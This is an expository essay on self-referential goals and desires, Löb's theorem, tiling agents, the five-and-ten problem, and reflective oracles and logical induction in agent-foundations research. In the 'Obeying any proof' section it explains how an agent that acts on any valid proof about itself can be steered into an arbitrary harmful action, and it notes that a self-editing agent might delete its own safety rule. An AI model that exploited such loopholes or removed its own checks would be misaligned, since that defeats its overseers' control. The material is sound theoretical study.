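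The remaining option is to revise logic. Jerzak prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether Mal gets what she wants, and the same goes for Ben. His main reason is that this answer also works for the liar sentence. Philosophers who keep classical logic usually restrict the rules for the word "true" instead, and many of them think the liar arises because we want our language to express so much. That diagnosis doesn't fit Mal and Ben, whose problem involves no claims about sentences, and Jerzak tentatively suggests that they could even be cats.

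A defender of classical logic therefore needs separate repairs for truth and desire. Jerzak shows that the two differ by imagining a change of vocabulary. If "beer" had meant what "red wine" means, the sentence "Beer is red" would have been true, but a person who wants red wine would still not have wanted beer.

The strength of this argument depends on the new logic's drawbacks. Jerzak restricts proof by contradiction and gives up the rule that lets us infer "if P then Q" when Q follows from supposing P. He also needs a more complicated "if and only if" to keep the two statements about Mal and Ben true. Someone who relies on those rules everywhere else might reasonably prefer two separate solutions.

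### A tester and a helper

The same thing could happen to two artificial agents. Suppose a company has a tester, whose goal is that the agent assigned to it fails, and a helper, whose goal is that the agent assigned to it succeeds. The tester can make an assigned translation program fail by corrupting a file, and the helper can make an assigned booking program succeed by supplying a missing password. But if the scheduling software assigns the tester and the helper to each other, they are in the same position as Mal and Ben, even though the wording of their goals hasn't changed.

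Suppose the company's records initially mark both agents as failed, and a script updates the tester's result, then the helper's. Since the helper is marked as failed, the script marks the tester as successful, and therefore the helper as well. If someone runs the script again, the helper's success makes the tester fail, which makes the helper fail. Each run reverses both results, so the recorded results depend on how many times someone has run the script.

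Two testers assigned to each other cause a different problem, because they have two consistent results, like the earlier pair of agents that each want the other to fail. Two helpers also have two consistent results, since they either both succeed or both fail. They resemble a group of friends in Jerzak's paper who each want to eat wherever the others most want to eat, and so never choose a restaurant. Engineers who tested each agent separately, or only with others of its own kind, would miss the paradox, so they would also have to check which agents are assigned to each other.

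It is difficult to deny that the case is possible for these agents, because the goals are in files and the assignments are in a table. It is also difficult to separate a goal from its satisfaction condition, because the company defined success by that condition. The company can, however, change the design, for example by never assigning testers and helpers to each other.

### Wanting to be badly off

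One person's desires can create a similar circle. According to desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. In 2004, Fred Feldman published an objection to these theories based on someone who wants their life to go badly, and Ben Bradley developed it in 2007.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, defends a theory of this type and gives a numerical example of the objection. In the example, a person's welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of their satisfied desires minus the total intensity of their frustrated ones. Skow imagines that his desires for things like cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, most of them frustrated, together contribute −6 to his welfare. He also desires, with intensity 10, that his welfare be negative. If that desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is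 positive, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied.

The contradiction depends on the strengths of the desires involved. If his other desires contributed −12, satisfying the desire to be badly off would raise his welfare only to −2, so he would get what he wanted without contradiction. Skow also describes a person with just two desires, one for peanuts with intensity 20 and one to be badly off with intensity 10. While he eats peanuts, his welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and his desire to be badly off is frustrated without contradiction. But as he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens, and once its intensity drops below 10, the paradox appears.

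Skow's solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Suppose that welfare can range from −M to M. In the simplest version, the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M when welfare is W, so it is completely satisfied at the lowest possible level and completely frustrated at the highest. Welfare must then meet the equation

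W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M),

whose solution is W = −6M/(M + 10). If M is 20, for example, welfare is −4 and the desire is satisfied to degree 0.2. The calculation is consistent, because −6 + 10 × 0.2 = −4. The straight-line formula isn't essential. As long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously as welfare changes, without sudden jumps, there is some level of welfare at which the two sides agree.

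These are degrees of satisfaction, not of truth. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has not run it in three hours, but Skow suspects that the desire is still partly satisfied. He therefore gives up the principle that a desire is satisfied if and only if its content is true, which is the second of Jerzak's options.

Skow can't rely on that option alone, however. Suppose someone's desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 1 if their welfare is negative and to degree 0 otherwise. The jump between 1 and 0 brings back the contradiction. Skow answers that nobody can have such a desire, and that people who think they have one can't tell by reflection how their desires work. This is a fair reply about people, whose desires are hard to inspect, but it is much less convincing for a machine, because a programmer could write the all-or-nothing condition in one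 line that anyone could read.

### Whether anyone can have such a desire

Skow accepts that some paradoxical desires are impossible, such as the desire that this very desire not be satisfied. He considers the view that a desire divides possible situations into those the person wants and those the person doesn't, and disposes the person to act accordingly. No consistent division matches this desire, so on that view nobody has it. A man who paid a hypnotist to implant the desire might sincerely believe that the treatment had worked, but he would be wrong.

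It is harder to call such a desire impossible when it belongs to a self-loathing man in a bar who understands what welfare is and wants his own to be negative. It is harder still when two people are involved. In Skow's example, A's only basic desire is for B to be well off, and B's is for A to be badly off. If getting what one wants is what makes one well off, they are in the same position as Ben and Mal. Bradley rejects the claim that such desires are impossible, since it depends on the theory under attack. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure, finds nothing incoherent in wanting to be badly off. Skow is less sure that there is a neutral way to decide which desires are possible, but he still prefers a theory that allows these.

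*Contextual Impossibility* (Chappell, 2005) discusses Adolf, who desires that more desires be thwarted than fulfilled. If the world's other desires are evenly divided, his desire is fulfilled if and only if it is thwarted, as in the earlier case of a team's evenly split goals. Chappell first concluded that nobody could ever have such a desire, since it seemed odd for the existence of a desire to depend on the outside world. He changed his mind after considering the sentence "Most statements on this page are false". If everything else on the page is false, that sentence is clearly meaningful and true. He therefore decided that Adolf's desire is impossible only in the situations that make it paradoxical.

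Those situations are slightly more common than Chappell allows, because they do not require an exact balance. Suppose eleven of Adolf's other desires are thwarted and ten are fulfilled. Fulfilling this desire would make the totals equal, so it would be thwarted. Thwarting it would make the totals twelve thwarted and ten fulfilled, so it would be fulfilled. The larger problem is that Chappell's revised view is the cautious denial that Jerzak rejects. On that view, a stranger on the other side of the world could remove Adolf's desire by getting a beer, without affecting Adolf in any other way.

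Pruss offers a way to make this less strange by separating two sides of a desire. One explains what a person does and feels, and the other gives the desire content, so that something could satisfy it. Normally they go together. In the paradoxical case, he argues, at least one of the two people has only the explanatory side, which he calls a quasi-desire. The idea came partly from Heath White, a commenter on his post, who compared such desires to wanting it to be true that "toves are slithy". Someone could be talked into wanting that, even though the words are nonsense and nothing would satisfy the desire.

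This view keeps classical logic. When Ben changes his mind, Mal's desire loses its content, but her behaviour and feelings don't have to change. The view leaves open whose desire is empty, however. If Mal has only a quasi-desire, Ben's desire for her satisfaction can be real and simply frustrated. If Ben has only a quasi-desire, Mal's can be real and satisfied. Pruss considers treating the malevolent party's desire as the empty one, on the Socratic view that nobody truly desires what is bad, but he also sees a case for treating both as empty. Jerzak avoids the choice by letting both desires keep their content and giving no verdict on whether either is satisfied.

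There is still better reason to think that Mal has her desire than that the hypnotist's client has the desire that this very desire not be satisfied. Mal's desire, unlike the client's, affects what she does in almost every situation, from ice cream to job applications, and only an unlucky choice by Ben makes it paradoxical. The tester's goal has likewise guided its behaviour through many earlier assignments, so an engineer can expect the tester to start sabotaging the helper, even though no amount of sabotage would give either agent a consistent result.

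## Löb's theorem and what an agent can prove about itself

A goal can also refer to what an agent can prove. Unlike "fail at this goal", the goal "be unable to prove that you have achieved this goal" can be achieved without contradiction, because a statement can be true even if the agent cannot prove it. There are still limits on what an agent can prove about its own success and reasoning, and most of them follow from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

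### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. Take an agent that reasons in a system S that includes Peano arithmetic, and write □P for "P is provable in S", which means that some finite list of permitted steps leads from the axioms to P. A computer can check such a list mechanically, so □P is a statement about a calculation, and S can express it. Three rules hold for □:

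- Necessitation: if S proves P, then S also proves □P, because it can check the proof.
- Distribution: S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because anyone with both proofs can join them together.
- Positive introspection: S proves □P → □□P, so whatever is provable is provably provable.

Mathematicians who trust Peano arithmetic accept □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true", for every sentence P. Löb's theorem shows that S itself can prove □P → P only if it already proves P. Ahrenbach (2024) recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability.

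For the derivation, suppose that S proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P", or ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). S can then prove each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → P). This is half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), by distribution.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), by distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by positive introspection.
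6. □ψ → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → P, from line 6 and the supposition that □P → P.
8. ψ, because line 7 is exactly what ψ is equivalent to.
9. □ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

This argument works for any P, so if S could prove "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1", it could prove that 2 = 1.

Written as a formula, Löb's theorem is □(□C → C) → □C. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, a LessWrong post, sets a puzzle that misreads it as (□C → C) → C. If C has no proof, □C is false, so □C → C is true, and the misread formula would make C true. Since 2 = 1 has no proof, 2 = 1 would follow. The theorem requires S to have proved □C → C, but the puzzle only assumes it. Line 8 then gives ψ only under that assumption, and line 9 doesn't follow because necessitation applies only to what S has proved outright.

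Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "S is consistent" means that S cannot prove ⊥, written ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If S proved this formula, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Success without proof

Let G be the statement that the agent achieves its goal. For the liar-like goal "fail at this goal", the condition is G ↔ ¬G, which leads to a contradiction whether G is true or false. For the goal "be unable to prove that you have achieved this goal", the condition is G ↔ ¬□G, where □G means that the agent can prove G. Goals of the second kind are Gödelian because their conditions concern what the agent can prove about the goal itself. Kurt Gödel used a sentence with the same structure in 1931.

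Suppose that S proves G. By necessitation, S also proves □G. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so S also proves ¬□G and is inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G, which is all the goal requires, so the goal is achieved.

The agent can follow this argument and prove "if S is consistent, then I have achieved my goal". It can't prove that S is consistent, so it can't conclude that it has achieved its goal. If S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent also can't prove that it has failed, because a proof of ¬G would yield a proof of □G, which is false.

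A colleague with a stronger system can finish the argument. If the agent itself adopts "S is consistent" as a new axiom, it can now prove its success, provided "prove" in the goal means "prove in S". If it means "prove in whatever system you are using", the goal now concerns the stronger system, and the agent again cannot prove that it has succeeded.

The third goal is "be able to prove that you have achieved this goal", or G ↔ □G. It resembles the truth-teller-like goal "achieve this goal", for which both verdicts were consistent and nothing decided between them. But here the equivalence includes □G → G, so S proves G by Löb's theorem. The agent can write out the proof by replacing P with G in the ten lines above.

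| Goal | Condition | Is it achieved? | Can the agent prove that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at this goal | G ↔ ¬G | No consistent answer | No consistent answer to prove |
| Be unable to prove that you have achieved this goal | G ↔ ¬□G | Yes, if S is consistent | No, if S is consistent |
| Be able to prove that you have achieved this goal | G ↔ □G | Yes | Yes |

None of these goals gives the agent anything to do. The goal "press the button, and be unable to prove that you have achieved this goal" adds an action. Its condition is G ↔ (a ∧ ¬□G), where a means that the agent presses. Pressing had no consistent verdict under "press and fail at this goal", but under the new goal an agent that presses succeeds if S is consistent, and an agent that doesn't press fails.

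An agent still can't benefit if it presses only after proving that pressing would achieve the goal. If it found that proof and pressed, S could prove that it had pressed, and therefore prove G. S would then prove both ¬□G, which follows from G, and □G, by necessitation. This can't happen if S is consistent, so the agent never presses, and it fails. An agent that pressed because S is very probably consistent would succeed, so only the demand for proof prevents the first agent from achieving the goal.

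Armstrong mentions a goal that is worse than Gödelian, which is to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of oneself. Suppose the more intelligent version uses a stronger system, which proves everything the agent's present system does and more. If the stronger system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement, so the present system can't either. If the agent upgrades itself, the target becomes the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent version, so the goal fails at every level. The goal might be achievable if the more intelligent version had given up some of the agent's axioms, because the agent could then prove things that the other version couldn't.

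### Why a prover cannot approve its equal

The same theorem causes trouble for agents whose goals are not self-referential. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models a self-modifying AI as an agent that builds a very similar agent, which may build another, and so on. These are called tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles. Fallenstein's December 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, states that such an agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof in its own system that a → G.

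Imagine a robot whose goal is to keep a greenhouse above freezing tonight. It considers handing over to a successor that has the same goal, the same rule and the same system S, but more time to calculate. The robot can't work out in advance what the successor will do, since the point of the successor is to do the calculations. All it knows is that whichever action b the successor takes, S will contain a proof that b keeps the greenhouse above freezing. To approve the handover, the robot has to get from "S proves that b works" to "b works". It needs, for every action b open to the successor,

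□(b → G) → (b → G).

By Löb's theorem, S can prove that a proof of b → G would be right only if it already proves b → G. One of the successor's possible actions is to open all the windows. S should not prove that opening them on a frosty night keeps the greenhouse warm, and if it doesn't, it can't prove that a proof of that statement would be right. The robot can't prove that no such proof exists, either. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that S fails to prove even one statement would prove that S is consistent, which S can't do if it is consistent.

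This is the Löbian obstacle. A stronger successor is no easier to approve, because its system would include all the proofs in S, and the robot can't vouch even for those. The robot has the same difficulty with its later self if it wants to leave a calculation until tomorrow and then act on the result. The robot could check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts, but that restricts the successor to plans the robot has time to check.

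The obstacle limits self-trust but does not make the robot's goal paradoxical. The greenhouse either stays above freezing or doesn't. The successor might do the job perfectly, but the robot's own rule doesn't allow the robot to let it try.

### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for each agent to build a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Adding the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves P, then P" to Peano arithmetic for every P gives a stronger system. An agent using it can trust proofs in Peano arithmetic, but not proofs in the stronger system itself. Adding the matching axioms for that system gives a third, which lets an agent trust proofs in both systems below it. An agent whose system was built in three such steps can approve a successor whose system took two, which can approve one whose system took one, which can approve one that uses plain Peano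 arithmetic. That last agent can't approve another that uses Peano arithmetic. Each generation can justify less than its parent, although the usual reason for building a successor is to get a more capable agent.

In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that treats the obstacle as part of a larger problem they call Vingean reflection. The problem is how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are more intelligent than it is.

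Another remedy is to change the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Ahrenbach starts from the logician Raymond Smullyan's observation that a reasoner who believes statements behaves much like a system that proves them, so we can read □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The derivation still works if the agent can form self-referential sentences and the three rules hold. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief have those rules. Many also have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent then knows that axiom too, and by Löb's theorem it knows every statement, including the false ones. Logics of belief have a similar problem if they include the axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent, because by Löb's theorem the agent then believes a contradiction.

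Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection. In the two replacement logics, knowledge is still true and beliefs are still consistent, but an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. Each logic also adds a rule linking belief to knowledge. In the first, an agent that believes a statement can't also *believe* that it doesn't know the statement. In the second, the agent can't *know* that it doesn't know the statement. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger rule, that agents believe all their beliefs to be knowledge, because it would bring positive introspection back.

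Ahrenbach considers the loss of positive introspection realistic, since people are often unsure whether they know something. But an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of S can't give it up, because positive introspection for provability in arithmetic is a mathematical fact. The agent would need some other kind of belief to do so.

The knowledge half of both logics also has a more serious problem. Let K be "the agent knows that", and take the sentence κ ↔ ¬Kκ, "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knows κ, then κ is true, so the agent doesn't know it. That proves ¬Kκ, and therefore κ. Both logics keep necessitation, so the agent knows κ. The derivation of this contradiction, known as the knower paradox, doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, but a logic that allows this one must restrict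 either necessitation or the axiom that knowledge is true, in addition to avoiding Löb's theorem.

A newer line of work does not require proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had no positive result, but *Understanding Trust* sketches some for agents that maximise expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which builds on this work, says their theorem shows that a certain type of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given coherent probabilities and logical omniscience.

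Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, which no real computer does. Assuming it also removes much of the original problem, because the greenhouse robot wanted a successor that could work out things it couldn't, and an omniscient agent has nothing left to work out. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to relax this assumption for agents that learn over time, by allowing them an error whose average goes to zero in the long run.

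### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that accepts proofs about its own behaviour too readily has the opposite problem. Someone offers it a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and all it wants is money. *Embedded Agency* describes a simple program that knows its own source code and still takes the $5. In outline, the program works like this:

```
search the proofs in S, up to some length, for one that shows
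    "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y"
    for some x greater than y
if the search finds one, take $5
otherwise, take $10
```

Since taking $5 gives $5 and taking $10 gives $10, we'd expect the search to find nothing and the program to take the $10. But let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". In classical logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so "if I take $10, I get $0" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. The argument goes as follows.

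1. Suppose that P is provable, with a proof short enough for the search to reach.
2. The search finds that proof, or another with x greater than y, and the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. S can check steps 1 to 3, because they only describe what a known program does.
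5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
6. With a long enough search, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The proof of P is called spurious. It is valid and everything in it is true, but the statement "if I take $10, I get $0" holds only because the proof leads the agent not to take the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

*question issue with the 5 10 problem*, a LessWrong post, objects that the argument treats "P is provable" as equivalent to "the agent finds a proof of P", though the two can differ greatly depending on how the agent searches. The argument does need to specify the search, and the program above does so by checking every proof up to its limit and treating any success the same way. Step 5 then needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Ahrenbach says Andrew Critch has proved.

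For other programs, the result depends on the order of the search. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that evaluates each action separately. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever an agent's earlier self would have committed to.) For each action, the agent tries the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first one that S proves would follow. It then takes the action with the highest recorded amount. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether S proves a given statement.

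Suppose the agent tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. If S proved that the agent won't take the $10 bill, S would also prove "if I take $10, I get $0". The agent would then record $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, so it wouldn't take the $10 bill. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that the agent won't take the $10 bill, and the agent takes the $5 bill. If the agent had tried $10 first for the $10 bill, it would have recorded the correct amount and taken that bill. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the real amounts and on the first amount it tries for each action.

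An agent that looks for short proofs first is safe in the simplest version of the problem, because the proof that choosing $10 yields $10 is very short. But in Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the natural proof is longer because the program that pays the better amount must first finish a long calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it can leave out that calculation. If the calculation ended by paying $0 instead of $10, a spurious proof might even lead the agent to the right choice.

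Fallenstein points out that the tiling agents don't have this problem, because they need a proof only about the action they take. The "if" part of that proof is true, so the proof can't be spurious. An agent that accepts any action provably worth at least $7 is safe for the same reason. It never takes the $5, because a sound system can't prove that the agent's action is worth at least $7 when it is worth $5.

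The danger comes from comparing actions, since the agent then needs a claim about an action it won't take. Even if an agent takes the $10 by default and switches only to an action it can prove is better, a spurious proof can make it switch to the $5.

### Obeying any proof

The five-and-ten agent acts as though it follows the rule "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I will take it". *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, another LessWrong post, shows the problem with such rules through an example without money. Let X be any action, and suppose an agent's rule is to do X if it can prove that it will do X, and otherwise to drink coffee. The rule makes □X → X true, and S can prove this from the rule's definition. By Löb's theorem, S proves X. The agent finds the proof and does X, however pointless or harmful X is.

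An agent that obeys *every* proof about its own action can be manipulated. *pitfalls with proofs* describes the statement to prove as "when presented with this specific proof, the agent takes action X". Because the agent obeys valid proofs, a proof of this statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. The same method works for a different action Y, so the agent's behaviour depends on which proof it sees first. In a similar example from Slepnev (2012), an agent checks every proof it receives and acts only on valid ones, but this does not protect it, because a proof-searching program gives it a valid proof in favour of the worse action.

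The circularity can also be useful. Ahrenbach describes research on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose that each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. It can then be proved that if "both cooperate" is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so they cooperate. Unlike in the five-and-ten problem, someone chose these rules because they would produce this result.

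### Defying the proof

The best-known repair makes the agent do the opposite of what S proves about it. In Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent first applies a rule proposed by Vladimir Nesov: if S proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action immediately. The post calls this "playing chicken with the universe". The agent compares actions only if no such proof exists.

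In the case of the two bills, suppose that S proves "if I take $10, I get $0". S also proves "if I take $10, I get $10", directly from the program that pays out the money. The agent can't get both amounts, so S proves that it won't take the $10. The rule then makes it take the $10, which means that S has proved something false. If S is sound, this never happens, so there is no spurious proof and the rule is never triggered. The agent compares the correct amounts and takes the $10.

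Slepnev applied the rule to Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The agent proves what would follow from each choice, leaves the second box and gets the million.

S can't accurately prove what this agent won't do, just as nobody can show Ismael's box of lights an accurate forecast. Benson-Tilsen shows that, in the model with a fixed search order, defiance is the only strategy that guarantees the best action when the designer knows only which actions and amounts are possible. The agent has to begin each search with the highest possible amount or a symbol for infinity. If S proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would record that highest amount for it and then have to take an action that S had ruled out.

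The repair has several costs:

- Slepnev's version needs the halting oracle, since the agent has to know that no proof exists, and no ordinary program can determine that in general.
- It also needs a provable result for every action. If there is none for some action, the agent makes no choice at all.
- The agent deliberately gives up some self-knowledge. It can't prove in S that it will leave the $5, even if that would help it plan what to do next.
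- Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. Nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

Nesov's rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. If such an agent is certain that it won't take an action, it can't calculate that action's expected utility, because calculating probabilities given that action would require dividing by zero. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to take any action that has probability zero, but Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, smaller than any ordinary positive number.

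*Embedded Agency* finds that a little uncertainty often isn't enough to avoid the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case. Uncertainty about its own hardware lets the agent do the calculation, but the answer may be foolish. Suppose the agent nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be disastrous, because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left even if the right path is better.

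*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats random exploration as the probabilistic counterpart of the defiance rule. The agent occasionally takes each action at random, at times it cannot predict, and so learns what that action leads to. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that plays often enough would eventually take the $10 at random and see that it gets $10.

Exploration can still mislead an agent when others respond to what they expect it to do. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might excuse it as a one-off. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes it a policy, the interviewer will see the policy in the code and hire someone else.

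## Whether probability removes the paradox

If verdicts can be numbers between 0 and 1, the goal "fail at this goal" has a consistent verdict of ½. It matters whether that number is a degree of success or a probability of success.

### Rules without jumps

Let s be the degree to which a goal is achieved, and let f(s) be the degree to which the goal's condition then holds. A value of s is consistent if s = f(s). For "fail at this goal", f(s) = 1 − s, so the only consistent value is ½. According to *The Liar and Related Paradoxes*, Lotfi Zadeh had already given the liar sentence this value using fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth.

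Every continuous rule f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a solution of this kind. The graph of f fits in a square with s along the bottom and f(s) up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains exactly the points where s = f(s). At the left edge, the graph is on or above the diagonal, because f(0) is at least 0. At the right edge, it is on or below the diagonal, because f(1) is at most 1. Because f is continuous, its graph has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

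Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of values at once. *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* uses it to show that sentences about each other's truth always have a consistent set of values if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are continuous. For example, when the tester and the helper are assigned to each other, both succeed to degree ½.

Under one common set of rules, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" takes the larger. Assigning ½ to every sentence is then always consistent, as long as the sentences mention only complete truth and complete falsehood. But this makes ½ less informative, because two helpers assigned to each other can also have ½ each, although they could equally well both succeed or both fail. "Achieve this goal" becomes s = s, which is true for every value of s, so it now has infinitely many consistent verdicts instead of two.

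Finding the solution is a separate problem. The company's script reversed the tester's and helper's results on every run, so it would turn a value of 0.3 into 0.7 and then back into 0.3. If it averaged the old and new values, it would reach ½ in one step.

### A rule that jumps

The rule "succeed if the probability of success is below ½, otherwise fail" has no solution. Here f(s) is 1 when s is below ½, and 0 when s is ½ or more. Since f only returns 0 or 1, a solution would have to be 0 or 1, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. In the picture, the graph runs along the top of the square as far as the middle and then along the bottom, so it jumps over the diagonal. This is also why Skow's solution failed for the all-or-nothing desire to be badly off.

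Choosing success instead of failure at exactly ½ doesn't help, because the jump is still there. But if the outcome at exactly ½ can be random, with any odds, the graph gains a vertical line that joins its two pieces and crosses the diagonal at ½. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, covers rules like this one that allow a range of values at some points.

### Oracles that answer at random

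*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies this idea to programs that query an oracle about themselves. *Embedded Agency* explains that oracles, such as the halting oracle some proof-searching agents use, usually form a hierarchy. Each one answers questions only about machines on lower levels, much like Tarski's levels of language. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. Given a number p and a program that outputs 0 or 1, it answers whether the probability of a 1 is above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer at random.

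Suppose an agent tries to take whichever action is less likely according to an accurate forecast. It asks an oracle whether the probability that the agent will press a button is above or below ½. The agent presses if the answer is "below" and doesn't press if the answer is "above". If the oracle answers "above" with probability q, the agent presses with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would always answer "above". Then q would be 1 and the agent would never press, which is a contradiction.
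- If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would always answer "below". Then q would be 0 and the agent would always press, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly ½, the oracle may answer at random, and q = ½ is consistent.

The agent defies every answer it gets, but the oracle never makes a mistake. If the oracle answers "above" and the agent doesn't press, the answer is still acceptable because the question was about the agent's probability of pressing, which is exactly ½. The agent might get the opposite answer if it asked again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same example and concludes that any valid reflective oracle must answer this "liar" machine with probability ½. If the agent asked about 0.8 instead of ½, by the same reasoning it would press 80% of the time.

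Three patterns are consistent for an agent that takes whichever action is *more* likely according to the forecast. It can always press, never press, or press half the time. A reflective oracle's answers must match one of these patterns, but the oracle's definition doesn't determine which.

Fallenstein and colleagues mainly wanted to explain how agents can reason about each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Two programs that each run the other's code to predict its choice will loop forever. Even if they could predict each other perfectly, whichever was about to lose would switch.

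With a reflective oracle, an agent can compare its two actions without running its opponent. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, where U₁ and U₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above ½ and takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes. The paper proves that these agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads half the time.

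The original proof covers programs with two possible outputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adapts it to programs with more than two. The adapted version covers rock-paper-scissors, where each player makes each move a third of the time.

Nobody can build a reflective oracle as an ordinary program. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a computer could revise its estimates of the oracle's answers until they settled, but might never be able to confirm that they had. *Embedded Agency* adds that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power.

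Kusum uses the oracle to build a predictor that learns from experience. It combines many hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Suppose a device shows a red or green light each day, always choosing the colour that the predictor calls less likely and letting the oracle decide ties. Whenever the predictor favours one colour, it loses more than one bit of accuracy compared with the hypothesis that describes the device. Kusum proves that the total loss can't exceed the length of that description. So if the description is 50 bits long, the predictor will favour a colour on at most 50 days on average, however long the device runs. On all the remaining days, its forecast is exactly ½.

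### Prices that close in on the threshold

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that needs no oracle. A real computer could run it, though far too slowly to be practical. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The main requirement is that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at these prices.

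For each day n, take the statement "on day n, the price of this statement is below 80 cents". If the price kept falling to 75 cents or less, the statement would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying shares and gain at least 25 cents on each. If the price kept rising to 85 cents or more, the statement would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling shares that turn out to be worthless. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so the price converges to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

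Each day's price is a definite number, so each day's statement is either true or false. It is true at 79.9999 cents and false at 80. A trader who bought below 80 cents and sold at 80 or above would always profit. The theory excludes such traders by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader who buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must trade very little in between. As with the rules for degrees of success, continuity makes a stable value possible.

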